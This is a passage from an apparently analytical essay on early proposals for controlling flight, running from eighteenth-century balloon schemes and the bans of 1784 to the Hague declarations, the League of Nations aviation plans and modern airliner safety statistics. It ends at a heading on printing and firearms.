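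In 1787, Resnier de Goué, a general and diplomat, published a book under the transparent pseudonym "Reinser II". Its title means "The Universal Republic, or Winged Humanity United under the Rule of Reason". *French Air Power through the lenses of speculative fiction (1783‑1930)* treats it as perhaps the earliest reference to French air power. Resnier wanted people to wear wings, not ride in balloons, and he included drawings of the costume and calculations that show a limited grasp of the physics. Berland (1991), *La vie prodigieuse et aventureuse de Guillaume Resnier (1729-1811) le général volant*, is a biography of him.

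In the future Resnier imagined, people with wings carry food and other goods to wherever they are scarce, so hunger and poverty disappear, and then ignorance and violence do too. Flying peacekeepers from all nations end war because no army can stand up to them. These two uses of flight, carrying goods over any barrier and attacking from above, had worried earlier writers, but Resnier expected both to do good because a reasonable government would direct them.

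Because Resnier wanted one republic for the whole world, his peacekeepers would be closer to a very large national police force than to the early form of international control they resemble. By imagining a world that had already united, he avoided the hardest problem of international control, which is getting separate states to obey a body that none of them runs.

The peacekeepers in his plan win because they are overwhelmingly superior, yet in his title Resnier promises wings to humanity in general. If everyone can fly, wings give the peacekeepers no advantage, and they would have to win by numbers, weapons or discipline. If only they can fly, the people who command them have the power that Lana feared, and everyone else has to hope that reason really governs them. Resnier could have reduced this conflict by restricting armed flight to the republic and leaving cargo flights open to all,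 which is roughly how d'Argenson's kingdom would have worked.

### L'Ange's thousand bombers

L'Ange was born in 1743 in Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, and chose to become French. He entered the Lyon academy's competition on steering balloons. Ten years later, when France was at war with much of Europe, he was a justice of the peace in Lyon and a committed revolutionary. His 1793 book, whose title promised a "remedy for everything", proposed an "ascending fleet" of a thousand balloons loaded with explosives. They would fly at high altitude and wipe out an army of a hundred thousand "slaves", meaning the soldiers of kings, without injuring a single Frenchman.

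The plan required each balloon to dispose of a hundred soldiers, but a drifting balloon could not reliably find them. L'Ange expected engineers to solve this problem. According to *French Air Power through the lenses of speculative fiction (1783‑1930)*, he thought hot-air balloons would develop into steerable airships that France could build in large numbers.

L'Ange wanted France to become a military power in the air before any other country did, not to protect the public from flying machines. If France was the first to launch a fleet, he wrote, the French people would be "master of the world, and the saviour of all peoples". He seems to have seen no conflict between the two. Like Lana, he imagined only one side with aircraft. But a French fleet would have given Austria or Britain a strong reason to build its own, which would have spoiled his plan.

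He put his proposal before the Lyon city council, but it never reached the Committee of Public Safety, which was directing the war from Paris. He was guillotined in November 1793, a few weeks after the book came out. Villatoux and Dégardin find no sign that writings like his influenced the officials who created the French balloon corps the following spring.

A gentler scheme did reach the Committee in December 1793. Jean Alexandre, a gilder from Poitiers, wanted a flotilla of paper balloons that would each carry a hundred pounds of leaflets and scatter them over enemy soldiers and French rebels. The leaflets would include a drawing for those who could not read. He was so sure of success that he made arrangements to keep order among the deserters he expected. The Committee did not reply. In 1830 he sent a new version to King Louis-Philippe, also without success. The balloons would have hurt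 nobody, but they too would have given the government power over people on the ground, including its own citizens.

### Did anyone want the state to own every flying machine?

None of these writers proposed a state monopoly on flight. L'Ange's fleet would have belonged to the nation, but a nation can own bombers without forbidding its citizens to keep balloons. Gusmão wanted a prohibition on everyone else, but he, not the state, would have been the owner. D'Argenson wanted neither state ownership nor a prohibition. Resnier imagined humanity with wings, which is close to the opposite of a monopoly.

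When people cite early writers as having wanted governments to control flight, it matters which kind of control the writers proposed. D'Argenson's police would act against people who misused their machines, whereas an exclusive privilege stops everyone except its holder from flying, however harmless they are. An armed service may not restrict private flyers at all, and it can add to the danger by giving other countries a reason to arm themselves in the same way.

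Historians may have overlooked a proposal for full state ownership. *French Air Power through the lenses of speculative fiction (1783‑1930)* draws on research into more than 1,100 French works of fiction about flight from 1780 to 1940, which would not include a private memorandum or a book in another language. D'Argenson's own note stayed among his papers for decades.

It would not be surprising if nobody had proposed state control of flight before 1800. Before 1783 the only working machines a state could have owned were Gusmão's small balloons, and afterwards it was probably too late to impose control. Gusmão's rule could have worked while he was the only person who knew how to fly. But by the end of 1783 large crowds had watched balloons go up, and copying one took little more than paper, cloth and a fire.

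## What did governments do once balloons flew?

In August 1783, the French authorities told the public that balloons were harmless. By the following summer, officials in Paris, Aix, Genoa, Vienna and St Petersburg had banned or restricted them. These balloons ranged from paper toys to a machine that could lift four people, and the toys may have worried officials more.

### The notice of August 1783

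On 27 August 1783, Jacques Charles launched an unmanned hydrogen balloon from Paris. It came down about 45 minutes later near Gonesse, where villagers took it for a monster and destroyed it, as Scheutz (2019) recounts in *Ballonfieber und Ärostatische Wuth*, a study of ballooning in the Vienna press. Worthington adds that they tied the remains to a horse's tail and dragged them through the fields.

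The French Government's *Notice to the Public!* is dated the day of the launch and names two officials, De Sauvigny and Lenoir, the head of the Paris police. They explained that a balloon full of hot air or hydrogen rises until it is in balance with the air around it, and that larger experiments would follow. They told anyone who saw a globe like a darkened moon in the sky that it was only a machine, which "cannot possibly cause any harm" and would some day be useful.

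The notice contains no prohibition, although Worthington describes it as a reply to Gonesse that forbade interference with balloons. According to the notice, nobody could foresee where the balloon would land, so officials probably drafted it before they had any news from the village. The first official measure therefore only informed the public. This was an inexpensive and sensible way to deal with panic, though it can't have reached everyone. In 1788 two showmen, the Enslen brothers, released gas balloons shaped like people and animals from Vienna, and country people at Asparn took a flying horseman for a Turk or the devil.

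The government was more cautious about putting people in balloons. Scheutz reports that Louis XVI agreed to a manned flight only after long resistance, and that there was talk of sending up prisoners sentenced to death. A king could decide on flights case by case while only a few well-known experimenters wanted to fly, but this became impractical once anyone could launch a small balloon from a back garden.

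### The bans of 1784

In 1784 Paris issued a police ordinance on balloons, which histories of air law usually date to 23 April. Police ordinances in eighteenth-century France were city orders on safety and public order. The title of this one, given in Simonnin's *Ordonnance de police qui fait défense de fabriquer et faire enlever des ballons*, describes a ban on making balloons as well as launching them. Including the makers was a good idea because a workshop is easier to find than the person who launched a balloon that has drifted away.

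The title suggests a complete ban, which seems to conflict with the police permits that Worthington describes. Both can be right if the police banned the balloons they thought most dangerous and licensed the rest, or banned only those without a permit. Flying legally was evidently possible, since promoters spent weeks that summer advertising a large manned balloon in the *Journal de Paris*.

The parlement at Aix, the high court of Provence, made its own ruling in 1784. The title of Regina's *Arrest du Parlement portant défenses de fabriquer et faire enlever des ballons* forbids making balloons and sending them up in nearly the same words as the Paris ordinance, so whoever wrote one had probably seen the other. Provence would hardly have needed its own ruling if the Paris ordinance had applied to the whole kingdom, so permits were probably required only in Paris.

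Other governments acted in the same months. On 12 May 1784 the *Wienerisches Diarium*, a Vienna newspaper, reported that Genoa had joined several other states in issuing a strict ban. The paper complained that an "aerostatic rage" was turning a valuable invention into a pointless and dangerous toy.

Five days later the government of Lower Austria, on the emperor's orders, issued its own ban, which Scheutz quotes at length. It forbade anyone to launch balloons carrying a fire "between the houses and gardens", because of the danger of fire. Officials accepted that balloons filled only with gas would not set anything alight, but they banned these from the same places "to avert all confusion", without explaining what confusion they meant. People could still launch either kind in open country.

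Catherine II of Russia went further and banned balloon flights from 1 March to 1 December 1784. In *Aeromania and Enlightenment*, Baudin (2019) reports that she gave the risk of fire as her main reason. This was a good reason, since most buildings in Russian towns were wooden. The dates fit this explanation, because a burning balloon is presumably less dangerous in winter, when snow covers the roofs.

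Britain seems to have left more to private owners. When Vincent Lunardi, a secretary at the Neapolitan embassy, wanted to fly from London in August 1784, he asked Chelsea Hospital if he could use its courtyard, according to HistoryNet. In Germany, officials issued traffic rules for at least one ascent in 1785, which survive as the Science Museum Group's *Official German traffic regulation notice for Balloon ascent event*.

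### Fire

A hot-air balloon stays up only while the air inside is hotter than the air outside, so a balloon launched without a fire soon comes down. Goethe, who helped launch a balloon at Weimar in June 1784, wrote that it did not stay up for long because they had not dared to send fire with it. Less careful people hung a pan of burning fuel under the balloon. A crew could tend the fire or put it out before landing, but small balloons had no crew and came down wherever the wind took them, perhaps with the fire still burning.

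Small balloons soon became common. Sellers offered kits for making and flying them, according to the Getty's account of the Paris engraver and balloonist Jean-François Janinet. In Vienna, a carpenter advertised balloons already filled with gas, at about six and a half florins for one a foot across. Paper balloons raised over burning straw were cheaper. *Balloon Madness*, a study of ballooning in early America, quotes Francis Hopkinson of Philadelphia, who told Benjamin Franklin in May 1784 that he and his friends had been amusing themselves with these.

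In 1785 a balloon set fire to the centre of Tullamore in Ireland and burned around 100 houses, a figure from the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG). The Austrian and Russian rules, made about a year earlier, were meant to prevent this kind of accident, so they were largely anticipatory. They didn't require much foresight, though, because everyone knew that a burning object could set fire to a roof. Officials only had to notice that a balloon could do the same, which is much easier than working out how flight would affect war or crime.

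Large balloons burned as well. On 17 July 1784 Peter Carnes tried to go up from the yard of a Philadelphia workhouse. His balloon hit the prison wall and threw him clear, and a few minutes later it caught fire and exploded. He would probably have died if he had stayed on board, and the burning balloon could have come down anywhere in the city.

### Crowds

On 3 May 1784 two balloonists at Bordeaux called off a flight because of the weather. People outside the garden, who did not know why there was no balloon, forced their way in and broke the seats. The watch opened fire, killing one man and wounding two. The crowd then attacked the café where the balloonists were hiding. A second man died there, and seven or eight people were hurt. *Évènement à Bordeaux le 3 mai 1784* (Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu, 2020) records eleven arrests, two death sentences and two sentences of five years in the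 galleys.

In Paris on 11 July, a crowd gathered in the Luxembourg Garden to see the abbé Miolan, a priest and physics lecturer, go up with Janinet in a balloon about 100 feet tall. A Moscow newspaper quoted by Baudin reported a crowd of up to 15,000 and tickets at three livres, or six for some places. If everyone paid, the organisers took about 45,000 livres, nearly forty times the Lyon academy's prize for steering a balloon. The day was hot, and according to one guidebook people waited from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. After three hours, Miolan had barely filled the first 25 feet of the balloon.

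The crowd eventually tore up the balloon and burned it with the equipment and the planks of the enclosure. The organisers went into hiding. According to Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu (2020), in *Évènement à Paris le 11 juillet 1784*, the watch cleared the garden at about half past six. Nobody got their money back. Many people decided that Miolan had known all along the balloon would not fly, and Parisians spent weeks mocking him in songs and cartoons.

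Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu classify both events as disturbances at a show that turned into riots, which seems right. Neither balloon left the ground. The crowds were angry because they had waited for hours, or paid, and seen nothing, and a cancelled opera might have had much the same effect. The watch's guns were the deadliest thing at the scene in Bordeaux. A better way to announce cancellations might have saved lives there, and Miolan's balloon might have survived if the crowd had been promised refunds.

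The riots came too late to explain the first rules. If the usual date is right, the Paris police issued their ordinance ten days before the trouble at Bordeaux. Baudin suggests that Catherine too may have been worried about public order, and mentions Gonesse and the Miolan affair, the riot at the Luxembourg. But that riot happened more than four months into her ban, so at most it confirmed her decision. Gonesse could have influenced her from the start, although the only damage there was to a balloon.

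### What became of the robbers and invaders?

None of the reasons on record from Genoa, Vienna or Russia concerns flying thieves, fugitives or armies, and no government set up anything like the air police d'Argenson imagined. This is fairly good evidence that officials were thinking about more ordinary dangers, but it isn't conclusive, because a government that wanted to keep people calm probably wouldn't have announced that soldiers might arrive by air.

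Officials also had good reason not to worry. A thief who could not steer his balloon was not much of a threat, and a crowd would probably have followed him to where he landed. Escaping abroad, the crime Gusmão's petition had warned about, was possible, but a fugitive could have had to wait months for a good wind. Jean-Pierre Blanchard and John Jeffries flew from Dover to France on 7 January 1785 in about two and a half hours. Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier, who wanted to cross in the other direction, waited months for the right wind. When he set off on 15 June, his balloon failed and he and his passenger fell to their deaths.

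When governments thought about invasion by balloon, they thought of invading other countries. Scheutz reports that the French government spent 100,000 francs on Pilâtre de Rozier's balloon, partly with a landing in England in mind. Frederick the Great of Prussia remarked that Britain ruled the seas and France the sky, while Austria and Russia were land powers. Baudin thinks that Catherine probably agreed and saw little point in competing for the air when her armies were winning on the ground. There is no sign that military considerations led to a ban in either France or Russia.

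Catherine also thought balloons were childish and useless, and compared them to the cures of Franz Mesmer, whom she called a charlatan. Joseph II, the Austrian emperor, was more polite, telling Blanchard in 1786 that he would be welcome in Vienna once he had found some use for his invention. If they were right, people would lose almost nothing from a ban, so even a small risk of fire was enough to justify it. Pluche's characters had argued about whether the benefits of flight would outweigh the crime, but in 1784 hardly anyone got any benefit from balloons except entertainment.

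### Did the rules work?

The best evidence of officials supervising a balloonist comes from Vienna. Johann Georg Stuwer, who put on firework displays in the Prater, a large park, built a hot-air balloon with a wooden ship fixed underneath. The police required a trial before he could show it to the public. On 25 June 1784 his son and an assistant went up three times with four hundredweight of ballast, while twelve men struggled to hold the balloon on its ropes. On 6 July it carried four people in front of 15,000 spectators.

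The trial was useful because it confirmed, before thousands of people came to watch, that the balloon could fly. Nobody seems to have done this for Miolan, whose own show came five days after Stuwer's. But the trial did not make Stuwer's balloon safe. On 25 August the wind snapped the rope and carried the crew north. They damped the fire and managed to land on a narrow bank of the Danube. The next summer workmen accidentally set the balloon alight, and it rose, tore and collapsed.

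Stuwer's shows did not break the ban of 17 May, which applied to built-up areas. That ban would have been harder to enforce against people with small balloons, who could launch one at night in a minute or two and be far away by the time it landed on a roof. Nobody seems to have counted these balloons before or after the rules, so it is hard to say whether their number fell. Neither Worthington nor Villatoux and Dégardin mention anyone being refused a permit or punished under the French rules. The harsh sentences at Bordeaux followed a riot, which was already a crime before balloons existed.

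Large ascents became less fashionable, but mostly for reasons other than regulation. Villatoux and Dégardin write that the French craze lasted until 1785 and ended because flights had become more common, balloons could not be steered and they lacked practical uses. In Vienna, the main problem was money. A public subscription for a manned balloon failed there in early 1784, before the ban, and Scheutz attributes the long gap after Stuwer's attempts to the financial risk.

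Russia is the most plausible case of a ban that worked. A Frenchman called Mesnil made two attempts in Moscow in February and March 1784, and Baudin credits Catherine's order with preventing a Russian craze. The next Moscow attempt that Baudin mentions was in 1802, and it also failed. Most of the people who knew how to build a large balloon were abroad and asking to come, including Blanchard and one of the Montgolfiers, so Catherine could turn them away, which was much easier than searching every house for paper and straw.

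### A balloon corps

In the 1790s the French government began flying balloons itself. The chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, who served on a commission looking for new means of defence, examined more than twenty proposals for using balloons in war. On 2 April 1794 the Convention, the revolutionary assembly, created the first company of *aérostiers*, or military balloonists. The company's orders limited it to watching the enemy and sending signals.

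The company held its hydrogen balloon on a cable, so it did not need to be steered. It first used one in war on 2 June 1794, at the siege of Maubeuge, and again at the battle of Fleurus on 26 June. But the company had to build a brick furnace to make hydrogen and bring the balloon along whenever the army moved. Some generals also distrusted it. Villatoux and Dégardin write that Jourdan, who commanded at Fleurus, resented the credit the balloon got for his victory. In 1796 Guyton wrote bitterly that generals who had often won without balloons might not want one now, in case people thought the fight had been unfair. The army got rid of its balloons in 1799.

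Like the fleet that L'Ange had wanted, the corps was a state's use of a technology, not a safety regulation. As Villatoux and Dégardin describe the decree, it gave the army a new way to observe the enemy and took nothing away from private balloonists. The limit to observation and signals was a government's instruction to its own soldiers about a tethered balloon. The government could have changed it at any time, so it was not an early version of the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons. The decision in 1799 to put the balloons away had little to do with danger. The generals found them a nuisance, and putting them away did not reduce the risk of fire in French towns.

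## Were the early warnings about flight right?

Nearly everything that Lana, Gusmão, Pluche and d'Argenson feared from flying machines has happened at least once, mostly about two centuries after they wrote. Two more forecasts date from the first months of ballooning. The abbé Bertholon's essay on fire dropped from balloons appeared in the proceedings, printed in 1784, of a meeting of the Société Royale des sciences at Montpellier on 10 December 1783. Benjamin Franklin discussed invasion by balloon in a letter dated 16 January 1784, one of the two letters from France in *Experiments with Balloons, 1783*.

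| Danger | Warning | First clear case | Delay | Did it reach the feared scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of cities | Lana, 1670 | Austrian forces send unmanned balloons with bombs over Venice, 1849 | 179 years | Yes, in the Second World War |
| Escape from justice | Gusmão, 1709 | A man awaiting trial in California hijacks an airliner to Cuba, 1969 | 260 years | No |
| Robbery from the air | Pluche, 1732 | Robbers land a helicopter on a cash depot in Stockholm, 2009 | 277 years | No |
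| Smuggling | Implied by Pluche, 1732 | Pilots fly liquor into the United States during Prohibition, 1920s | About 190 years | Partly, in the drug trade |
| Useless fortifications | D'Argenson, by 1740 | German glider troops disable the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael, 1940 | At least 200 years | Partly |
| Need for an air force | D'Argenson, by 1740 | Britain creates an air ministry and the Royal Air Force, 1918 | At least 178 years | Yes |
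| Surprise attack | Johnson, 1759 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 182 years | Yes, though no invaders landed |
| Fire on ships and powder stores | Bertholon, 1784 | German airmen blow up a British ammunition depot in France, 1916 | 132 years | Yes |
| Troops landing from the air | Franklin, 1784 | German parachutists land in Denmark and Norway, 1940 | 156 years | Yes |

Nobody keeps a full register of crimes involving aircraft, so these may not be the earliest robberies and escapes. The military dates are more certain, although some depend on what counts as a clear case.

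### Fire and soldiers from above

Bertholon thought artillery would be nearly useless against a balloon. In the passages that Villatoux and Dégardin quote, he points out that gunners would have to aim almost straight up at something that could rise, sink and travel by night. He was right about the danger to ammunition. In July 1916, German airmen hit the depot at Audruicq, near Calais, and destroyed about 8,000 tons of ammunition. At Pearl Harbor, a single bomb set off the forward magazine of the battleship *Arizona*.

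But he was wrong about the guns, and d'Argenson was right to expect that gunners would learn. *Looking Skyward* (Machoian, 2004), a study of the US Army's first airmen, describes a British trial in the 1890s in which a field gun brought down a tethered balloon at about 4,000 yards with its sixth shot. In 1898, Spanish rifle fire drove the US Army's only balloon from the field at San Juan Hill in Cuba.

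The siege of Paris in 1870 tested Bertholon's other idea, that balloons could carry people into and out of besieged towns. By Worthington's count, 65 manned balloons left the city with 164 passengers, including the minister Léon Gambetta, who went to rally the remaining French forces. The Prussians captured five of the balloons, and the wind carried one to Norway. Several balloonists tried to fly back, but none succeeded. Without steering, Bertholon's forecast could come true only for flights out, because they could land almost anywhere outside the enemy's lines, while flights in had to hit a small target.

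Franklin estimated that 5,000 balloons, each lifting two men, would cost no more than five ships of the line, the largest warships of the time. He argued that no prince could afford to cover his whole country with troops, so ten thousand men coming down from the clouds could do enormous damage before a force assembled to stop them. The Engines of Our Ingenuity identifies his correspondent as the physician Jan Ingenhousz.

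Franklin's arithmetic looks weaker beside another passage in the same letter, where he says that the hydrogen balloon of Charles and the Robert brothers took two or three days and nights of constant labour to fill. At that rate, an army with a hundred sets of equipment would have needed 100 to 150 days to fill 5,000 balloons. Hot-air balloons were quicker and cheaper to fill but had to be much bigger. With either kind, the whole fleet would have needed the same favourable wind, and the soldiers would have had no way home. Franklin may have been too optimistic about steering because he had heard that Charles and his companion had "perfect command of their carriage", which was true only of going up and down.

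His main point about defence was still correct, and armies did eventually land that many men from the air. In September 1944 the Allies landed about 35,000 men in the Netherlands by parachute and glider, more than three times his figure. He also hoped that such a threat would help convince rulers that war was foolish, but the rulers of 1914 and 1939 went to war anyway.

Franklin also made a more modest prediction, warning Ingenhousz that drawing a whole city out to see a balloon was a serious matter because disappointed crowds get angry. He needed no theory of flight to predict this, and a crowd in Bordeaux had just pulled down the house of a man who took their money and failed to launch a balloon. The crowd at the Luxembourg Garden proved Franklin right within six months.

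D'Argenson's prediction about fortresses is harder to judge. At Eben-Emael, about 80 men landed on the roof in gliders, put the main guns out of action with explosives and held on until the garrison surrendered the next day. But heavy howitzers had smashed the forts around Liège in 1914, so artillery was already making fortifications obsolete before aircraft did. His prediction of a new secretary of state is easier to judge. Winston Churchill was Britain's Secretary of State for Air from 1919 to 1921 (International Churchill Society, 2013), and France got its own air ministry in 1928.

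### Thieves and fugitives

The Stockholm robbery of 2009 closely resembled what Pluche's Count described. The robbers broke in through the roof, took about 39 million kronor and flew off. The police had the kind of air unit d'Argenson wrote about, but it could not take off because the robbers had left fake bombs outside the helicopters' hangar. Detectives on the ground later caught several of the gang.

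Such robberies are very rare. The Count imagined wings that any poor man could own, but an aircraft that can carry a burglar is expensive, noisy and easy to notice. It also needs fuel, somewhere to land and usually a trained pilot. Aircraft are more useful for smuggling because a smuggler can land in an empty field, and in the 1970s and 1980s traffickers flew large amounts of cocaine from Colombia towards the United States. None of the early writers seems to have mentioned smuggling, but their argument covers it, because a customs post is another barrier that a flyer can pass over. Small drones are closer to the Count's cheap wings, and smugglers already use them to drop drugs and phones into prisons.

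Gusmão's fear that criminals would fly to another kingdom came true most clearly in the late 1960s, when hijackers took dozens of American airliners to Cuba. Some of the hijackers were running from the police. Governments responded by searching passengers, and in 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back. Gusmão's own remedy, letting only one man fly, would have prevented the escapes but also all other air travel.

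### A century and a half early

Correctly predicting a harm does little to help a government decide when to act. D'Argenson thought flight might arrive in his own century, and it did, but if the king had set up the air police in 1740, its officers would have had few criminals to catch until the 1920s.

Seeing real balloons improved predictions surprisingly little. Bertholon and Franklin could see that balloons lifted people over walls, but they underestimated how long it would take to learn to steer them. Predictions of timing became more accurate once there were engines. In 1896 Captain William Glassford of the US Army predicted that airships or "flying machines" would carry explosives, and the first bombs fell from an aeroplane fifteen years later. In 1907 a retired British officer, Major Baden-Powell, warned that Britain would lose much of the protection of the sea. German airships bombed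 England in January 1915.

By the 1920s forecasters had the date nearly right but exaggerated the scale. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes the British theory of the "knock-out blow", which held that thousands of bombers would attack the cities at the start of a war, that casualties might run into millions, and that the country might collapse within days or weeks. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the Second World War, and the country did not collapse. Like Lana, these forecasters underestimated the defence. Radar, which helped fighters find the bombers, arrived a few years after Baldwin's speech.

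Some of the forecasters also had policies to promote. Glassford was lobbying for the army's balloon service, and Brigadier-General Groves, who did most to popularise the idea of the knock-out blow, wanted subsidies for civil aircraft that could become bombers in wartime. In France, Louis Baudry de Saunier wrote a novella in 1921 about a German air attack that destroys Paris in six hours at Easter 1924. *French Air Power through the lenses of speculative fiction (1783‑1930)* treats it as an argument for a strong national air force. Glassford was right despite his interest, but officials had good reason to be careful with the casualty figures.

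### From the five-year ban to the first bombs

The Hague Declaration of 1899 was the first international rule to address Lana's fear directly. It banned "the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods", whatever the target. Worthington compares it to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which governments renounced small exploding bullets. A practical advantage of such a complete ban is that anyone can recognise a violation without knowing what the attacker was aiming at.

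The American delegation proposed the five-year limit. Delegates had first favoured a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier argued that although a drifting balloon would kill people at random, a steerable one might strike the decisive point of a battle and shorten the war. A time limit was a reasonable way to handle this uncertainty, but it meant the ban would expire at about the time the weapon began to work.

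When governments met again in 1907, they proposed renewing the ban until a third peace conference, which the First World War prevented. Britain, which had stayed out in 1899, now accepted the ban, as did the United States. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. The renewed ban applied only between countries that had accepted it, and it stopped applying if any other country joined the war.

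The likely reason is that the ban no longer affected every country equally. France and Germany had working airships, and neither could be sure that the other would keep its word. Britain had a strong navy and would lose the most if an enemy could fly over its ships. Baden-Powell made this point in his warning the same year, although he wanted Britain to encourage invention, not to rely on a treaty.

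On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti threw four small grenades from an aeroplane onto enemy camps near Tripoli in Libya. The grenades did little damage, and the attack did not break the renewal because Italy had not signed it. By 1916, according to Worthington, German airships could carry five tons of bombs to London and return.

After the war governments tried to regulate targets. A commission of jurists drew up rules of air warfare at The Hague in the winter of 1922-23. The draft prohibited bombing intended to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives. Worthington objects that an air force could bomb a town for some other purpose and terrify its people anyway, and that almost any target offers some military advantage. He is right about the first gap but a little too harsh on the draft as a whole. It also listed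 the permitted targets and prohibited attacks even on these if they would involve bombing civilians indiscriminately. That would have ruled out much of what air forces were planning, which may be one reason no government ratified the draft.

### Handing aircraft to the League

Other people wanted to change who owned aircraft, not to ban them. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, the historian Waqar Zaidi traces plans for the international control of aviation from 1920s Britain to the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. The planners hoped that an international body could use airlines to bind countries together and an air force to punish aggressors.

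On 5 February 1932 the French war minister, André Tardieu, presented a plan of this kind. The Spectator (1932) reported that only the League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the First World War, would control heavy bombers, and that civil aviation would also become international. The French included civil aviation because a country that gave up its bombers but kept its airliners could arm the airliners and have an air force again.

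The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) explains how the scheme would work:

- Countries would forbid their citizens to build, own or use civil aircraft above a certain size, which the French left blank.
- Only bodies called International Air Transport Unions could own anything larger. Each would have an assembly of its member states and would license pilots, certify aircraft and choose the routes.
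- International companies would run the services, with staff from the member states.
- The League could requisition the Unions' aircraft at any time, and the member states would promise not to seize them.

The plan's weak point was that it relied on a promise. The airfields would still have belonged to the individual states, so a government planning a war could have surrounded the aircraft on its territory. The French nevertheless maintained that "all the difficulties presented by its realisation can easily be surmounted".

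British supporters drew up plans for a League air force. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a Labour politician and scholar of international relations, proposed a force of a thousand aircraft, all of them fighters. It would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. Its chief of staff would come from a small country, and its bases would be in small countries because they were less likely to seize them. Noel Baker doubted that fighters could stop purpose-built bombers, but they would face only converted airliners once every country had disbanded its air force.

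Another committee designed a corporation called World Airways, which would own every aircraft and aerodrome in the world. Ordinary people would buy its shares at post offices. The company could not insure itself against war, so shareholders everywhere would lose money if war broke out anywhere. The plan was ingenious, but a government willing to risk its own cities would hardly have held back to protect foreign shareholders' dividends.

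Noel Baker's plan for fighters depended on general disarmament. By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join, and L.E.O. Charlton, a former air commodore, calculated that the League would need about 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force had. Resnier de Goué's winged peacekeepers had the same problem in 1787, because a police force that can defeat any country has to be stronger than any of them expects to be. J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, argued that Europe would have to become a federation first, because no country would let the League decide when it went to war. The main disagreement seems to have been over whether a shared air force could come before a shared government, as its supporters thought.

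Early reactions at Geneva to Tardieu's plan were poor. In Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, the Germans ask where the disarmament is, and the Italians joke that Tardieu, faced with 57 armed states, wants to create a 58th. Their suspicion had some basis. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in the French archives for the view that the plan's designers did not intend to disarm. The conference did pass a resolution against aerial bombing in July 1932. A League of Nations (1932) paper on how to enforce it lists limits on air forces and an international regime for some civil aircraft.

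In February 1933 the British minister Anthony Eden told the conference that unregulated air power would bring "stark tragedy". According to Papers Past's *Control of Aviation*, the American delegate replied that controlling civil aviation was neither feasible nor desirable for the United States because of its geography. Britain weakened its own case by wanting to keep bombing for "police purposes" in outlying regions such as Iraq and the Indian frontier, where it was already using aircraft to control people. Germany left the conference that October. In June 1935 Eden told Parliament that pressing for new talks would serve no useful purpose (Hansard, 1935).

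Historians disagree somewhat about why the idea was so popular. Holman attributes it to fear of the knock-out blow combined with an older liberal faith in international law. Zaidi (2021), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, argues that fear of bombing does not fully explain the plans and that they also reflected British enthusiasm for aviation. The two accounts are compatible, but Zaidi's helps to explain why so many people who feared bombing proposed more flying under different control. The plans were never tried, so their failure at Geneva shows only that the main powers would not adopt them.

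The idea outlived the conference, and in 1944 New Zealand, with Australia's support, proposed a single, jointly owned world airline, according to ATAG's *A global airline and the visionary spirit behind the Chicago Convention*. Article 45 of the UN Charter provided for national air contingents, but *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) notes that no UN air force ever formed. In 1946 many of the same hopes shifted to atomic energy and the Baruch Plan.

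### Why airliners became safe

The early writers worried far more about people using flight to do harm than about crashes, although Johnson's prince did ask what would happen if he fell. Crashes were the main danger of peacetime flying. In 1908 Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge became the first person to die in an aeroplane accident, on a flight with Orville Wright.

Governments worked out most of the rules for flight very early. The legal scholar Lyall writes that at a conference in Paris in 1910 they nearly agreed on the registration of aircraft, their airworthiness and the competence of crews, but some states, notably Britain, did not want to grant a right to fly over their territory. The Paris Convention of 1919 settled the dispute by giving every state absolute sovereignty over its own airspace, and it adopted most of the other rules from 1910. These rules were largely anticipatory, since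 governments had drafted them before anyone ran a regular aeroplane service. The United States stayed out because of the treaty's link to the League of Nations, but countries elsewhere made similar regional agreements. The Chicago Convention replaced these agreements in 1944 and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency.

Before an aircraft can fly, a national authority has to certify it and license its crew, and its registration marks show which state is responsible for it. After an accident, the state where it happened has to investigate and report, so that airlines and manufacturers everywhere can fix the same fault. Certification is based on what people already know about the dangers, and investigations add to that knowledge.

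Flying is now very safe. ICAO's latest figures, from July 2026, show 2.2 accidents per million departures of scheduled airliners in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2024. Four of the 85 accidents were fatal. They killed 387 people, about one for every 13 million passengers, and 260 of those deaths came from a single crash at Ahmedabad in India, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. IATA (2026), the airlines' association, reports a lower rate for the same year, 1.32 accidents per million flights, but eight fatal accidents. It includes charter and cargo flights and leaves out less costly damage, which probably explains most of the difference. IATA's longer series is more informative than any one year. It shows one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012-16 and one per 5.6 million in 2021-25.

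It is hard to say how much of this is due to regulation, because engines, navigation and weather forecasts also improved. Airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 and airlines not on it had 2.55, but airlines that pass audits may also have more money and newer aircraft. African airlines had 7.86, compared with 0.16 in North Asia. African states had completed 19 per cent of their accident reports as the rules require, compared with 63 per cent worldwide. Poor oversight probably contributes to the African rate, though most of the accidents there involved turboprops, which have a higher accident rate than jets worldwide.

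The rules were easier to make work than the Hague ban. An airline loses money and passengers when one of its aeroplanes crashes, so it has its own reasons to learn from accidents, and a state gives up little by sharing what it finds. A bomber's crew, by contrast, intends to do damage, and a state that gives up bombers while its neighbour keeps them may lose a war.

Certificates and licences do not protect against people who want an aeroplane to crash. On 11 September 2001 hijackers turned four properly certified airliners into weapons and killed nearly 3,000 people. The French had been right in 1932 that airliners could serve as weapons, but they had expected governments to use them that way. The remedy was also much smaller than the one they had proposed. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, governments tightened the screening of passengers, and the airlines stayed in national and private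 hands.

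## How did states control printing and firearms?

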